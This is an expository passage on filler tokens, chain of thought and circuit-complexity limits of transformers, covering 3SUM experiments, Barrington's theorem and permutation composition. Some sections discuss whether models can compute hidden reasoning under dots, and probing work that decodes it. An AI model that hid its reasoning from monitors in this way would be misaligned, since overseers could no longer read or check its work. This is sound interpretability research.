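A chain of thought can follow the same plan by writing 11 74 28 83 37 90 and then the answer. Pfau and colleagues call such a chain parallelizable because each sum depends only on the list, not on earlier sums. Written tokens still provide serial links from the top layer back to the bottom, but this algorithm doesn't need them, so dots can replace the sums.

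### The quantifier-depth explanation

The formula for 3SUM contains three nested "there is" quantifiers, so its quantifier depth is three. Pfau and colleagues used quantifier depth to predict where filler tokens help.

A simpler problem, 2SUM, shows why depth three is a natural place for difficulty to start. 2SUM asks whether a list has two entries that add up to zero. Each position in the list can stand for one entry and use attention to search for its partner, which handles one "there is". The answer position then checks whether any entry found a partner, which handles the other. A single pass can therefore solve 2SUM without extra tokens. The same approach to 3SUM would need a position for every pair of entries, but the list has only $n$ positions, so filler tokens supply the rest.

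The argument is a heuristic, because one vector can hold information about several pairs, so Pfau and colleagues say that 3SUM is *likely* too much for a single pass. For three variables and 12 entries, the general construction by Merrill and Sabharwal uses 1,728 filler tokens. The algorithm above uses 66, because the list supplies the positions for the third variable.

### The experiment

Pfau and colleagues used a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with 4 layers, 6 attention heads, 384 numbers per vector and 34 million parameters. They trained it from random weights on 10 million problems and tested it on 2,000.

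In the filler condition, half of the training sequences contained the parallelizable chain of thought and the other half had dots in its place. At test time, every sequence had dots. In the immediate-answer condition, the model trained on questions followed directly by answers, and it went through the data 25 times instead of 5. The researchers also changed two training settings for this condition because the original ones made training unstable.

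With three-digit entries, the model learned to solve lists of six both with and without dots, but a gap appeared as the lists grew. At 12 entries, the model with dots was right 100% of the time and the model without them 66% of the time, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near-random. With 2,000 test problems, sampling error was only about two points either way. The model trained with filler also scored 100% when it wrote out the chain, so written reasoning was no more accurate than dots on this problem.

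Longer entries had a similar effect to longer lists. With eight entries, a gap appeared once each entry had six digits, and with ten entries, three digits were enough. The number of dots depended only on the length of the list, so longer entries made the problem harder without adding dots. In these runs, half of the immediate-answer model's training data consisted of written chains, because this mix gave it a higher score than immediate answers alone.

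### Do the dots hold the work?

The gap in accuracy doesn't prove that the model computes anything at the dots, so Pfau and colleagues tested whether it does. They started from a model trained on lists of 14 three-digit entries with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from various smaller numbers of dots.

Accuracy rose steadily as the layer got more dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of them. That fits an efficient version of the algorithm. Fourteen entries make 91 pairs, and the model had about twice that many dots, so it could have finished most of the work in the first half of the dots.

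The retrained layer could have done the work itself, since it was able to learn. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on a model trained with dots on lists of ten one-digit entries, a version that a transformer can solve without filler. There the retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. If retraining alone created a need for more dots, it should have done so here too. The steady rise on the harder problem therefore reflects results that the frozen layers had stored at the dots. The experiment doesn't show whether those layers followed the three steps above.

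### How firm the limit on immediate answers is

The failure at 66% accuracy is an empirical finding about one size of model trained in one way. No theorem implies that a four-layer transformer must fail at 3SUM with 12 entries. The list is only 36 digits, so the answer position could collect all of them in its vector of 384 numbers within two layers, and a large enough feed-forward network could then check the 220 triples.

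The known lower bounds concern a close relative of 3SUM that Sanford and colleagues call Match3. The task is to decide, for each entry in a list, whether it belongs to a triple that adds up to zero. They prove that a single attention layer cannot solve Match3 on long lists unless $m \cdot p \cdot H$ grows almost in proportion to the list length $N$. Here $m$ is the size of the vectors that attention uses, $p$ is the number of bits per number and $H$ is the number of attention heads.

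The proof splits the list between two people, Alice and Bob. Attention at one position is a weighted sum over the list, so Alice can add up her half and send Bob the partial totals, and Bob can finish the calculation. Alice and Bob exchange roughly $m \cdot p \cdot H$ bits, up to a very slowly growing factor. Some Match3 lists encode the question of whether Alice and Bob hold an item in common, and answering that question takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible items. If an attention layer that was too small could solve Match3, Alice and Bob could use it to answer with fewer bits than this minimum, which is impossible.

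This argument applies only to one-layer transformers. The lists it uses all start with a zero, so finding a triple that includes that entry amounts to finding a pair that sums to zero. Sanford and colleagues note that a small two-layer transformer can do this by finding the pairs in the first layer and collecting the results in the second.

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, remove the assumption about precision. They prove that even with infinitely precise numbers, a one-layer transformer cannot solve Match3 on long lists unless its vectors, its number of heads or its final feed-forward network grow with the list. The theorem covers only one layer, and the model in the filler experiment had four.

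For several layers there is only a conjecture, which Sanford and colleagues support with an informal argument about a triple hidden among random entries. In each attention step, a position can gain information about only a limited number of further entries, so after $D$ layers it depends on at most about $m \cdot p \cdot H \cdot D$ of them. To recognise the triple, some position must already have information about two of its members. If $m \cdot p \cdot H \cdot D$ is well below $\sqrt{N}$, probably no position ever does.

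Even if the conjecture is true, it implies little about lists of 12. Pfau and colleagues call the bound loose because the estimate would allow a transformer with 10 million parameters to solve lists of up to 10,000 entries. The bound is loose partly because Sanford and colleagues let the feed-forward networks compute any function. Only the flow of information between positions is limited, and at 12 entries that limit is no obstacle.

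Sanford and colleagues also show that extra layers can replace filler tokens on Match3. In their construction, each layer sends a batch of pairs to every position, which checks them against its own entry and then clears the space for the next batch. This works if the vector size times the number of layers is at least a constant times $N^2$. A model with many more layers and longer vectors than the 34-million-parameter Llama should therefore manage longer lists without dots. Pfau and colleagues expected this, because they doubted that adding digits would be a rich enough task for large models to benefit from filler.

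The four-layer model might be able to represent a solution for 12 entries that training failed to find. Pfau and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that the model learned short lists without filler in the same format. That rules out a problem with the format, but a task can also become harder to learn as it gets longer. In the parity experiments described earlier, two-layer transformers with enough filler for a known solution stayed at chance until they received extra training targets. The filler model on 3SUM also had such targets, in the form of the written chains, but the immediate-answer model at 12 entries had none. Its 66% accuracy is therefore best read as what this model learned from answers alone.

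### A question at the end of the input

Pfau and colleagues made their other task, 2SUM-Transform, hard by withholding information rather than adding computation. The model has to count the pairs of entries that add up to zero, which it can normally do in a single pass. But a transformation shifts every digit in the list by its own offset, and only the last token of the input identifies which of ten possible transformations applies. In one of their examples, 17 stands for 08 and 84 stands for 73.

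Causal attention keeps the entries' positions from using that last token, just as it keeps a long document's positions from using a question at the end. The model therefore can't match pairs at the entries' positions unless it prepares for all ten transformations at once.

The filler in this task was a second copy of the list, with a dot after each entry. At each copied entry, the model can look back at the transformation token and decode the entry, and later layers can match the decoded entries and count the matches. The chain of thought had the same layout, with the decoded entry in place of each dot. Both need a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list, which is far fewer than the number of pairs in 3SUM.

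| Condition | Best accuracy over five runs |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Immediate answer | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler recovered 14.9 of the 16.4 points gained from written reasoning. The table gives the best of five runs because results varied a lot, so a typical run did worse. The models reached 75% within their first pass over the training data, and the immediate-answer model barely improved after that. Pfau and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned little beyond which answers are common.

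### Which demonstrations teach a model to use dots

In the 3SUM experiment, half of the training data was chains of thought perfectly suited to dots. Pfau and colleagues then changed the training data but kept the task and architecture the same.

First they removed the chains and trained on filler sequences only, with lists of 14 three-digit entries. Accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than when the model answered immediately. The earlier results show that a model of this size can use the dots, but it did not learn the algorithm from the final answer alone.

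Then they put chains back, but of another kind. An *instance-adaptive* chain works through triples and skips the hopeless ones. For A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, it runs as follows:

1. The first digits of A, B and C are 1, 7 and 2, which add up to 10 and leave 0. This triple is worth checking, so the chain lists it and copies its entries.
2. The second digits, 5, 5 and 2, add up to 12 and leave 2. The triple fails.
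3. The first digits of A, B and D leave 9, and those of A, C and D leave 4. The chain passes over both triples without a word.
4. The first digits of B, C and D leave 0, and so do the second digits. The answer is "true".

This is closer to how a person would do it, and it saves effort because only about one random triple in ten passes the first test. But what appears at a given place in the chain depends on what came before. B, C and D come second in this example only because two other triples failed. In another list, the same place in the chain might contain work on a different triple, or digits copied from the first one. A dot at that place therefore can't be assigned a fixed triple, because determining which triple belongs there requires the results for all the earlier ones.

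Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on an equal mixture of these chains and filler sequences, using lists of 10, 12 and 14 entries and twice as many passes over the data as before. In eight of the nine runs, accuracy with dots stayed at or below the immediate-answer level. The other model, trained on lists of ten, scored over 95%. It still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it had mostly learned to do without them.

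This is the 3SUM result most relevant to sequential reasoning. The problem was the same throughout, and it has a solution with three dependent steps. The adaptive chain makes the problem look serial, but the problem doesn't require that order. The models learned from the chain but did not turn it into a parallel algorithm that they could run on dots. So a problem can be easily solvable with filler in theory, yet a model trained only on step-by-step solutions may fail to solve it that way. The evidence is nine runs of one small model on one task, and more training or a larger model might have given a different result.

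Pfau and colleagues therefore predicted that ordinary language models would benefit from filler if natural text contained parallel problems and also demonstrated parallel solutions to them. They doubted that it demonstrated such solutions, because people usually adapt their working to the particular problem.

London and Kanade found the same need for parallel training targets in their parity experiments. They conclude in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that models are therefore unlikely to hide much of their reasoning in filler.

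### Reading the numbers under the dots

The 3SUM model is small enough to examine layer by layer. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model of the same size and design and applied the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer into a ranking of tokens, as if that layer were the last. At the dots, the first two layers mostly ranked digits from the chain of thought highest. Dots began to rank first in the third layer and dominated in the fourth, where the digit that the chain would have contained often ranked second. Bharadwaj interprets this to mean that the model computes the steps early and overwrites them with dots just before the output.

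Bharadwaj changed the program so that whenever a dot ranked first, it chose the highest-ranked token that was not a dot. The model then produced readable reasoning steps, and its final answers were as accurate as before.

There are two reasons to doubt that these steps are the computation behind the answer. First, the digits in second place may be left over from training, since half of the sequences had a digit where the others had a dot. The lists had seven entries, close to the length of six at which the model in the original experiment needed no filler, and the training chains were instance-adaptive, a kind that had failed to teach models to use dots. Second, the altered procedure feeds each recovered digit back into the model. From the first digit on, the model is writing a chain of thought like those in its training, so the accuracy of its answers is weak evidence of what happens when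 it reads only dots. The experiment in which Pfau and colleagues removed dots is better evidence on that point, because the answer there depended on what the dots held.

Neither study establishes what happens in models thousands of times larger, where the prediction about parallel demonstrations has held up less well. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer some questions more accurately with filler, although they had no special training to use it.

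## Composing permutations of five objects

Dots were enough for 3SUM because the search takes three dependent steps however long the list is. Tracking a ball while someone rearranges a row of cups looks like a different kind of problem, since each move adds a step to the obvious method. Li and colleagues use the five-cup version as an example of a problem that a transformer can solve with written reasoning but, if a standard conjecture holds, not without it. Their argument depends on a theorem about circuits that David Barrington proved in 1986.

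### Five places and 120 moves

A permutation of five objects is a rule that sends each of the places 1 to 5 to one of those places, with no two sent to the same place. Cycle notation lists places in the order a ball would visit them as the rule is repeated. For example, (253) sends 2 to 5, 5 to 3 and 3 back to 2, and leaves 1 and 4 alone. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such rules, and they form the group S5. In a group, applying one rule after another always gives a rule in the group, and every rule has an inverse that undoes it.

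The task is to find the product of a sequence of $n$ permutations, which is the single permutation with the same overall effect. Suppose the sequence is (12), (253), (14), and we apply it from left to right, as in all the examples below.

| Start | After (12) | After (253) | After (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The product sends 1 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1, so it is (15324).

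Li and colleagues study a yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether the sequence returns all five objects to their starting positions. Any method that can answer this question can also find the product, by appending the inverse of each of the 120 possible permutations to the sequence and checking in parallel which one returns the objects to their starting positions.

The order of the sequence matters. A ball at place 1 ends up at place 2 if (253) comes before (12), but at place 5 if (12) comes first. Parity was easy for a threshold circuit because it depends only on the number of 1s, but here it isn't enough to count how often each permutation occurs.

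However, the grouping doesn't matter, so we can compose the first permutation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and then compose the results in pairs. Each round halves the sequence, so 16 permutations take four rounds. The UMass lecture *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* explains why each composition needs only a small circuit. To find where a ball ends up after two moves, the circuit only has to check the few places it could be in between. With five places, that takes five checks for each pair of start and end, or 125 AND gates and 25 OR gates for the whole product. The depth therefore grows as $\log n$, and the problem is in NC1. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds with polynomially many gates, and Barrington's theorem is the main reason to think it can't be done.

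### Turning a formula into a sequence of permutations

The theorem answered a question about machines with very little memory. A branching program of width five is a list of instructions for moving a ball among five places. Each instruction reads one bit of the input and applies one of two rules, depending on the bit's value. The program carries only the ball's place from one instruction to the next.

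In *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) pictures a chimpanzee that knows a handful of symbols and looks at a row of black and white squares one at a time, following a long list of instructions. To tell whether most of the squares are black, the chimpanzee would seem to need a running count, which it has nowhere to keep. Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured in 1983 that any program of fixed width needs exponentially many instructions for this task. Barrington showed that programs of width five can solve it, and every other problem in NC1, with a polynomial number of instructions.

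The proof translates a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs from the inside out. Each part becomes a program that leaves the five objects in their original order if that part is false, and applies a particular five-cycle, such as (12345), if it is true.

1. **A single input bit.** One instruction is enough: if the bit is 1, apply (12345), and otherwise do nothing.
2. **A different five-cycle.** Renaming the five places turns any five-cycle into any other. Applying the same renaming to every instruction changes the program's output cycle but not its length.
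3. **NOT.** Append the inverse of the output cycle to the last instruction. The program now moves nothing where it used to apply the cycle, and it applies the inverse, which is also a five-cycle, where it used to do nothing.
4. **AND.** Take a program for $A$ with output (12345) and one for $B$ with output (13542). Run $A$, then $B$, then a version of $A$ with the inverse output (54321), then a version of $B$ with the inverse output (24531).

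An OR is an AND with its inputs and output flipped, so these steps cover every formula.

In step 4, if $A$ is false, both of its runs do nothing, and the two runs of $B$ stand next to each other and cancel. The same happens if $B$ is false. If both are true, the program applies all four cycles, and because the order of permutations matters, they don't cancel:

| Start | After (12345) | After (13542) | After (54321) | After (24531) |
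|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, so

$$(12345)(13542)(54321)(24531) = (13254).$$

This is again a five-cycle, so the construction can be repeated. A product of the form $\alpha\beta\alpha^{-1}\beta^{-1}$ is called a commutator. It equals the identity, the permutation that moves nothing, exactly when composing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in either order gives the same result.

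Suppose the formula is ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND $x_3$. The four-instruction program above computes the inner AND, with output (13254). The outer AND needs a program with output (12345), so we rename the places by swapping 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, which turns (13254) into (12345). The outer program then runs the inner program, the instruction for $x_3$, the inverse version of the inner program, and the inverse instruction for $x_3$, for a total of 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 instructions.

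Each level of AND or OR multiplies the length by at most four, so a formula of depth $d$ becomes a sequence of at most $4^d$ permutations. If the depth is $c \log_2 n$, the length is at most $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial in $n$. A formula of depth 10 can have 1,024 inputs and become a sequence of up to 1,048,576 permutations. In *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, Cai and Lipton (1994) reduced the length for a balanced formula of size $s$ from about $s^2$ to about $s^{1.81}$, or roughly 280,000 permutations in this example.

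Each permutation in the resulting sequence depends on only one input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can compute the sequence. The formula is false exactly when the product is the identity. A constant-depth method for composing permutations of five objects would therefore also evaluate every logarithmic-depth formula in constant depth. In this sense, the problem is NC1-complete. The theorem is usually dated by its journal version, *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC¹* (1989).

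### Why four objects are not enough

Nested ANDs need commutators of commutators, and with fewer objects these run out. Take all the permutations that one can build from commutators, then all those that one can build from commutators of these, and keep going:

| Objects | All permutations | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
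| 5 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With four objects, only the identity is left after three rounds. A program built by Barrington's method would output the identity for any formula with three nested ANDs, whether it was true or false. Groups that shrink to the identity like this are called solvable. With five objects, the shrinking stops at the 60 even permutations, those made of an even number of swaps, so formulas can be nested to any depth.

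The failure of one construction doesn't make a problem easy, but Barrington also proved that products in any solvable group reduce to counting remainders. Three objects show how. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, with or without the swap (12) before it. A rotation followed by the swap has the same effect as the swap followed by the opposite rotation. All the swaps in a sequence can therefore move to the front, as long as each rotation changes direction once for every swap that passes it. The circuit needs two rounds of counting:

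1. For each rotation, count the swaps that come after it. If the number is odd, reverse the rotation.
2. Add up the rotations and keep the remainder after dividing by 3. Separately, check whether the total number of swaps is odd.

For example, the sequence might be a rotation by one place, a swap, then another rotation by one place. The first rotation counts as −1 because one swap follows it, and the last rotation counts as +1. The rotations add up to 0 and there is one swap, so the product is (12). A longer sequence needs larger counts but no more rounds.

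Permutations of four objects need four such stages, because the group breaks down into four layers of simple rotations. Threshold circuits can compute remainders in constant depth, so these products lie in TC0, and a transformer with logarithmic precision and enough filler tokens can compute them.

Barrington showed that a program with three places that must always end in one of two fixed permutations needs a number of instructions at least proportional to $2^n$ to test whether all of $n$ bits are 1. With five places, the construction above tests 16 bits with 256 instructions.

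Composing permutations isn't harder just because the group is larger. The thousand rotations of a ring with a thousand places form a much larger group than S5, but composing them only requires adding up the places moved. Barrington proved that computing products in any non-solvable group is NC1-complete, and the smallest such group is the one with 60 members in the table.

### What filler cannot do

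A transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can only solve problems in TC0, even with polynomially many filler tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that if TC0 is smaller than NC1, such a transformer can't compose permutations of five objects at every length without a chain of thought. Conversely, if the two classes were equal, the problem would be in TC0, and filler would solve it through the constructions that let filler reach all of TC0. Filler therefore fails on this problem if and only if TC0 is smaller than NC1. An unconditional proof that filler fails would settle this long-open question about circuits, so it isn't likely to come from studying transformers alone.

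The conjecture also rules out a model that is right on most sequences and wrong on a few awkward ones. Given any sequence $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$, pick random permutations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and replace it with

$$g_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2,\quad r_2^{-1} g_3 r_3,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n.$$

Neighbouring $r$'s cancel, so the new product is the old one followed by $r_n$, which is easy to undo. The new sequence is completely random, whatever the old one was. A solver that is right on 90% of random sequences could process many disguised copies in parallel, and the most common answer would almost certainly be right for the original. A number of copies proportional to $n$ is enough for every sequence of length $n$. Random sequences are therefore about as hard as the worst ones. This matters for experiments because researchers usually generate test sequences at random.

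A constant-precision transformer with polynomially many filler tokens cannot compose long sequences of permutations of five objects, and the proof needs no unproven conjecture. If each 1 in a bit string is replaced by the swap (12) and each 0 by the identity, the product is the identity exactly when the number of 1s is even. Composing permutations is therefore at least as hard as parity, which is outside AC0, while such a transformer can compute only functions in AC0. But this argument uses only two of the five objects. It also shows that the transformer can't track a ball under two cups when the sequence is long enough, so the result isn't evidence about what makes five objects special.

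The proof of the constant-precision limit has to account for rounding, which might itself provide serial steps. If a computer rounds after every addition, the total depends on the order of the numbers, and each new number moves the running total from one value to another, like the ball in a branching program. Li and colleagues show that this doesn't help, because if one running total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded. The additions can make two totals equal but can't reverse their order, so a machine of this kind can't count swaps. With logarithmic precision, Li and colleagues prove the TC0 limit only for fixed-point numbers. They leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers that are rounded after every addition.

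Li and colleagues also use their theory to explain an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly. The result fits the theory, but the theory doesn't predict it for any particular kind of question, and dots did help on 3SUM.

### Writing the running product

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the product so far after each permutation. For the sequence at the start of this section, the chain is (12), (1532), (15324). At each step, the last token is the product so far. Attention fetches the next permutation, and the feed-forward network looks up the product of the two in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Every step uses the same table. If the question is only where one ball ends up, the model can write the ball's place instead, and the table needs only 5 × 120 = 600 entries.

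This works because the running product contains all the information about earlier steps that is needed for the remaining ones. Specifying one of the 120 permutations takes about seven bits, and a written token can carry more than that. However, every step must be right. Because every permutation has an inverse, two different running products stay different when the same permutations are applied to both, so later correct steps can't repair an earlier mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would finish 16 steps without an error about 85% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

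Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate a circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, even with constant precision and vectors of length proportional to $\log n$. Each step of the running product needs a circuit of fixed size, so composing $n$ permutations takes on the order of $n$ tokens. The same holds for every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. For S5, the machine has 120 states, one for each possible running product.

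Another of their theorems covers transformers whose vectors can be polynomially long and have logarithmic precision. Such a transformer, if it writes $T$ tokens, can solve exactly the problems that a circuit with on the order of $1 + T$ gates can solve, where each gate can itself be any TC0 circuit of polynomial size. An immediate answer corresponds to a single gate, and each written token adds another gate that can use the results of the earlier ones. Filler tokens can only make a gate larger, and in this setting the gates are already as large as the class allows.

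### How long the chain must be

A chain with only about $\log n$ tokens doesn't help, because a circuit can try all such chains in parallel. Li and colleagues conclude that a constant-precision transformer with such a chain stays in AC0, so it still can't compose permutations, even of two objects. With logarithmic precision and fixed-point numbers, the transformer stays in TC0, so it can't compose permutations of five objects unless TC0 equals NC1.

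For constant precision, Håstad's bound on parity gives a stronger result. Trying all chains of $T$ bits multiplies the size of the circuit by $2^T$ and adds only a constant to its depth. But a circuit of depth $d$ needs about $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates for parity, so $T$ must be at least on the order of $n^{1/(d-1)}$. The chain must therefore grow at least as fast as some power of the input length, though the power gets smaller as the model gets more layers. The running product uses $n$ tokens, which is far more than this minimum. The length needed is somewhere in between, because a single pass can multiply short blocks of permutations, and the model then needs to write only one token per block.

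A different kind of lower bound, which needs no conjecture at any precision, comes from a problem called pointer chasing. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists the values of a function $f$ on $n$ items, such as who each person's boss is, and then asks for the result of applying $f$ to one item $K$ times. They prove that a transformer with a single layer needs a chain of at least

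$$\text{constant} \times \sqrt{\frac{n}{H\,d\,p}}$$

tokens to answer such questions correctly, where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the length of the vector that each head produces and $p$ the number of bits per number.

The proof turns the transformer into a conversation between two people, as in the lower bound for Match3:

1. Alice knows half of the function's values and Bob knows the other half. They arrange the items so that every value in Alice's half points into Bob's half, and the other way round. Following the pointers then means going back and forth $K$ times.
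2. They share the work on each attention sum as before, so simulating one written token takes two messages and $2H(d+1)p$ bits. A chain of $R$ tokens takes $2R$ messages.
3. If there are enough messages, Alice and Bob can simply send each other the next pointer, which takes $\log_2 n$ bits each time. With too few messages, they have to send each other large parts of their tables. A known theorem puts the minimum at about $n/(2000K)$ bits, less a small correction.
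4. Peng and colleagues set $K$ to one hundredth of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. If the chain were shorter than about $K$ tokens, Alice and Bob would exchange fewer bits than the minimum, which is impossible.

The bound shows that no encoding can keep the chain short as the tables grow, but it is weak at realistic sizes. For a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, $Hdp$ is 12,288, and the bound first reaches one token when the function has about 120 million values. Peng and colleagues point out that the result fails for more than one layer, although London and Kanade mention later work that extends some arguments of this type to several layers.

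The argument also doesn't carry over to five objects, where each function has only five values. If Alice holds the first half of a sequence of permutations and Bob holds the second, Alice can compose her half and send Bob the result in seven bits, however long the sequence is. Pointer chasing is hard because a lot of information has to move between positions. Composing permutations of five objects requires moving very little information, so if it is hard for a transformer, the difficulty comes from the number of rounds.

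### Sixteen permutations, counted out

These theorems don't determine what a particular model can do with a sequence of a particular length. To illustrate the limits, suppose a model has to follow one ball through 16 permutations. The counts below are our own calculations, not published results, and they leave out constant factors such as the number of layers per round.

One approach is to use filler tokens to check every possible path of the ball in parallel. The ball passes through 15 intermediate places, and each could be any of the five, so there are $5^{15}$ possible paths, or about 30 billion. Each path gets its own token, which checks whether the path agrees with the permutations. Exactly one path does, and the answer position applies the last permutation to the last place on that path. This takes a small, fixed number of dependent steps, but the number of tokens is impractical.

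The model can guess in two levels if the sequence is split into four blocks of four. Each block has five possible starting places and three intermediate places to guess, so working out where the block sends each starting place takes $5 \times 5^3 = 625$ tokens, or 2,500 for all four blocks. Guessing the three places between the blocks takes another $5^3 = 125$. The total is 2,625 tokens, or 2,125 if the model uses the ball's known starting place.

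**Merging in pairs** takes four rounds of composing neighbouring permutations, with 8 products in the first round, then 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 15. Here the model computes whole permutations instead of guessing, so each product needs only one position.

**Write the running product.** This takes 16 tokens, one after another.

The differences are much larger for a longer sequence:

| Method | 16 permutations | 4,096 permutations | Rounds for 4,096 |
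|---|---|---|---|
| Guess everything | $3 \times 10^{10}$ filler tokens | about $10^{2862}$ | 1 |
| Guess in two levels | 2,625 | about $3 \times 10^{46}$ (blocks of 64) | 2 |
| Guess in blocks of four | 2,625 | 852,625 | 6 |
| Merge in pairs | 15 products | 4,095 products | 12 |
| Write the running product | 16 written tokens | 4,096 written tokens | 4,096 |

At 16 permutations, filler tokens can make up for missing layers. A model without enough layers for four rounds of merging might still manage two levels of guessing, and the 2,625 filler tokens this takes are a small part of a modern model's context window. With a fixed number of levels $m$, the guessing method needs roughly $5^{n^{1/m}}$ filler tokens for $n$ permutations, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in $n$. This formula has the same form as Håstad's bound for parity in AND/OR circuits. At 4,096 permutations, two levels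 would take roughly $5^{64}$ filler tokens. For circuits with threshold gates, nobody has ruled out a much better method, but the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1 implies that no method with a fixed number of levels can use only polynomially many filler tokens.

Merging doesn't need any filler. The token at every second position can compute the product of its own permutation and the one before it. The token at every fourth position can then combine two of these products, and so on. Causal attention allows this because each merge uses only the current and earlier tokens. The number of layers needed grows very slowly with the length of the sequence. Merging a million permutations takes 20 rounds, so a model with 60 layers could use three layers per round. London and Kanade cite a proof by Liu and colleagues that covers the general case: a transformer with on the order of $\log n$ layers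 can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states on inputs of length $n$.

Barrington's theorem therefore concerns what happens as sequences get longer. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, then for any fixed number of layers there is a length beyond which the model fails even with filler. For a deep model, that length could be far greater than that of any sequence it is given, provided that its weights carry out the merging.

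## Tracking changing state: experiments with trained models

A transformer with enough layers to merge a sequence of permutations may still not learn to do so in training. Researchers have trained small models from scratch on state-tracking tasks, in which a list of updates changes a state step by step, and have tested existing large models on them.

### Four tasks with and without a chain of thought

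In 2024, Li and colleagues tested their theory on four tasks. One was adding numbers modulo 7 or 2, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth. Another was composing permutations of five objects, which is NC1-complete. Theorists believe the other two, iterated squaring and circuit evaluation, are even harder.

Iterated squaring starts with a number $r$, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by $p$, and repeats this $n$ times. The result is

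$$f(n) = r^{2^n} \bmod p.$$

Repeatedly squaring $r=2$ modulo $p=11$ gives 4, 5, 3, 9, 4 and so on. Merging works for permutations because the product of two is no harder to apply than either one. But merging 1,000 squarings gives the power $2^{1000}$, which itself takes 1,000 squarings to compute. Cryptographers conjecture that $n$ squarings take almost $n$ sequential steps, even with polynomially many processors, whereas problems in NC1 take only on the order of $\log n$.

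The conjecture applies when $p$ is the product of two large primes that the solver doesn't know. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that this doesn't meet the conditions exactly. With such a small $p$, the values soon repeat. In the example they cycle through 4, 5, 3 and 9, so the value after 1,000 squarings is 9, because 1,000 is a multiple of 4. A threshold circuit of constant depth could therefore solve the tested version by counting the squarings and using a large table. A model that fails on this version has failed to learn a shortcut, which is weaker evidence than failing on a task that needs many serial steps.

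In circuit evaluation, the input lists gates in order, each with its type and two inputs, and the model outputs the value of the last gate. This problem is complete for P, so if NC1 contained it, NC1 would contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A circuit's depth can equal its number of gates, with each gate depending on the one before. But Li and colleagues generated their circuits at random. If each gate takes its inputs from randomly chosen earlier gates, the longest chain usually grows only as the logarithm of the number of gates, so a typical test circuit may be far shallower than the worst case. Random sequences of permutations, by contrast, are about as hard to compose as any others.

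The models had eight attention heads and 512 numbers per vector, and Li and colleagues varied the number of layers and the length of the input. Each model trained on a million batches of 64 new problems, in one of three ways:

- **Base:** the model learns only to give the final answer.
- **Chain of thought:** the model learns to write the intermediate results, such as the running product, and then the answer.
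- **Hint:** the model learns to output the intermediate results at the positions of the input, but never reads them back.

The hint condition tests whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more to learn from. A hinted model is trained to predict the same intermediate results that a chain of thought contains, but its longest chain of dependent steps still equals its number of layers.

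| Task | No chain, with hints | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Remainders after dividing by 7 | shallow models manage moderate lengths | much better, especially on long inputs |
| Permutations of five objects | mostly about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5 | solved above a small number of layers |
| Iterated squaring | hard to learn | solved even with one layer |
| Circuit evaluation | worse than with a chain, especially with few layers | solved above a small number of layers |

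Models without hints did worse than models with them. Li and colleagues also scored the chain of thought more strictly, giving the model a correct chain and counting a success only if the model predicted every token in it.

The hint results show that extra training targets alone don't close the gap, but a model of that size might still be able to solve the task with the right weights. On remainders, a chain helped even though the task is easy to do in parallel.

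### Feeding results back to the bottom layer

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, isolated the effect of depth more directly. They trained two-layer transformers with 2 million parameters to compose up to 16 permutations of five objects, with the running product as a target at every position. They compared these with otherwise identical models that also fed the output at each position, a set of probabilities over possible tokens, into the bottom layer at the next position. This lets the model build on its earlier output, as it can with written tokens, while it is still reading the question. The addition increases the number of parameters by 7%.

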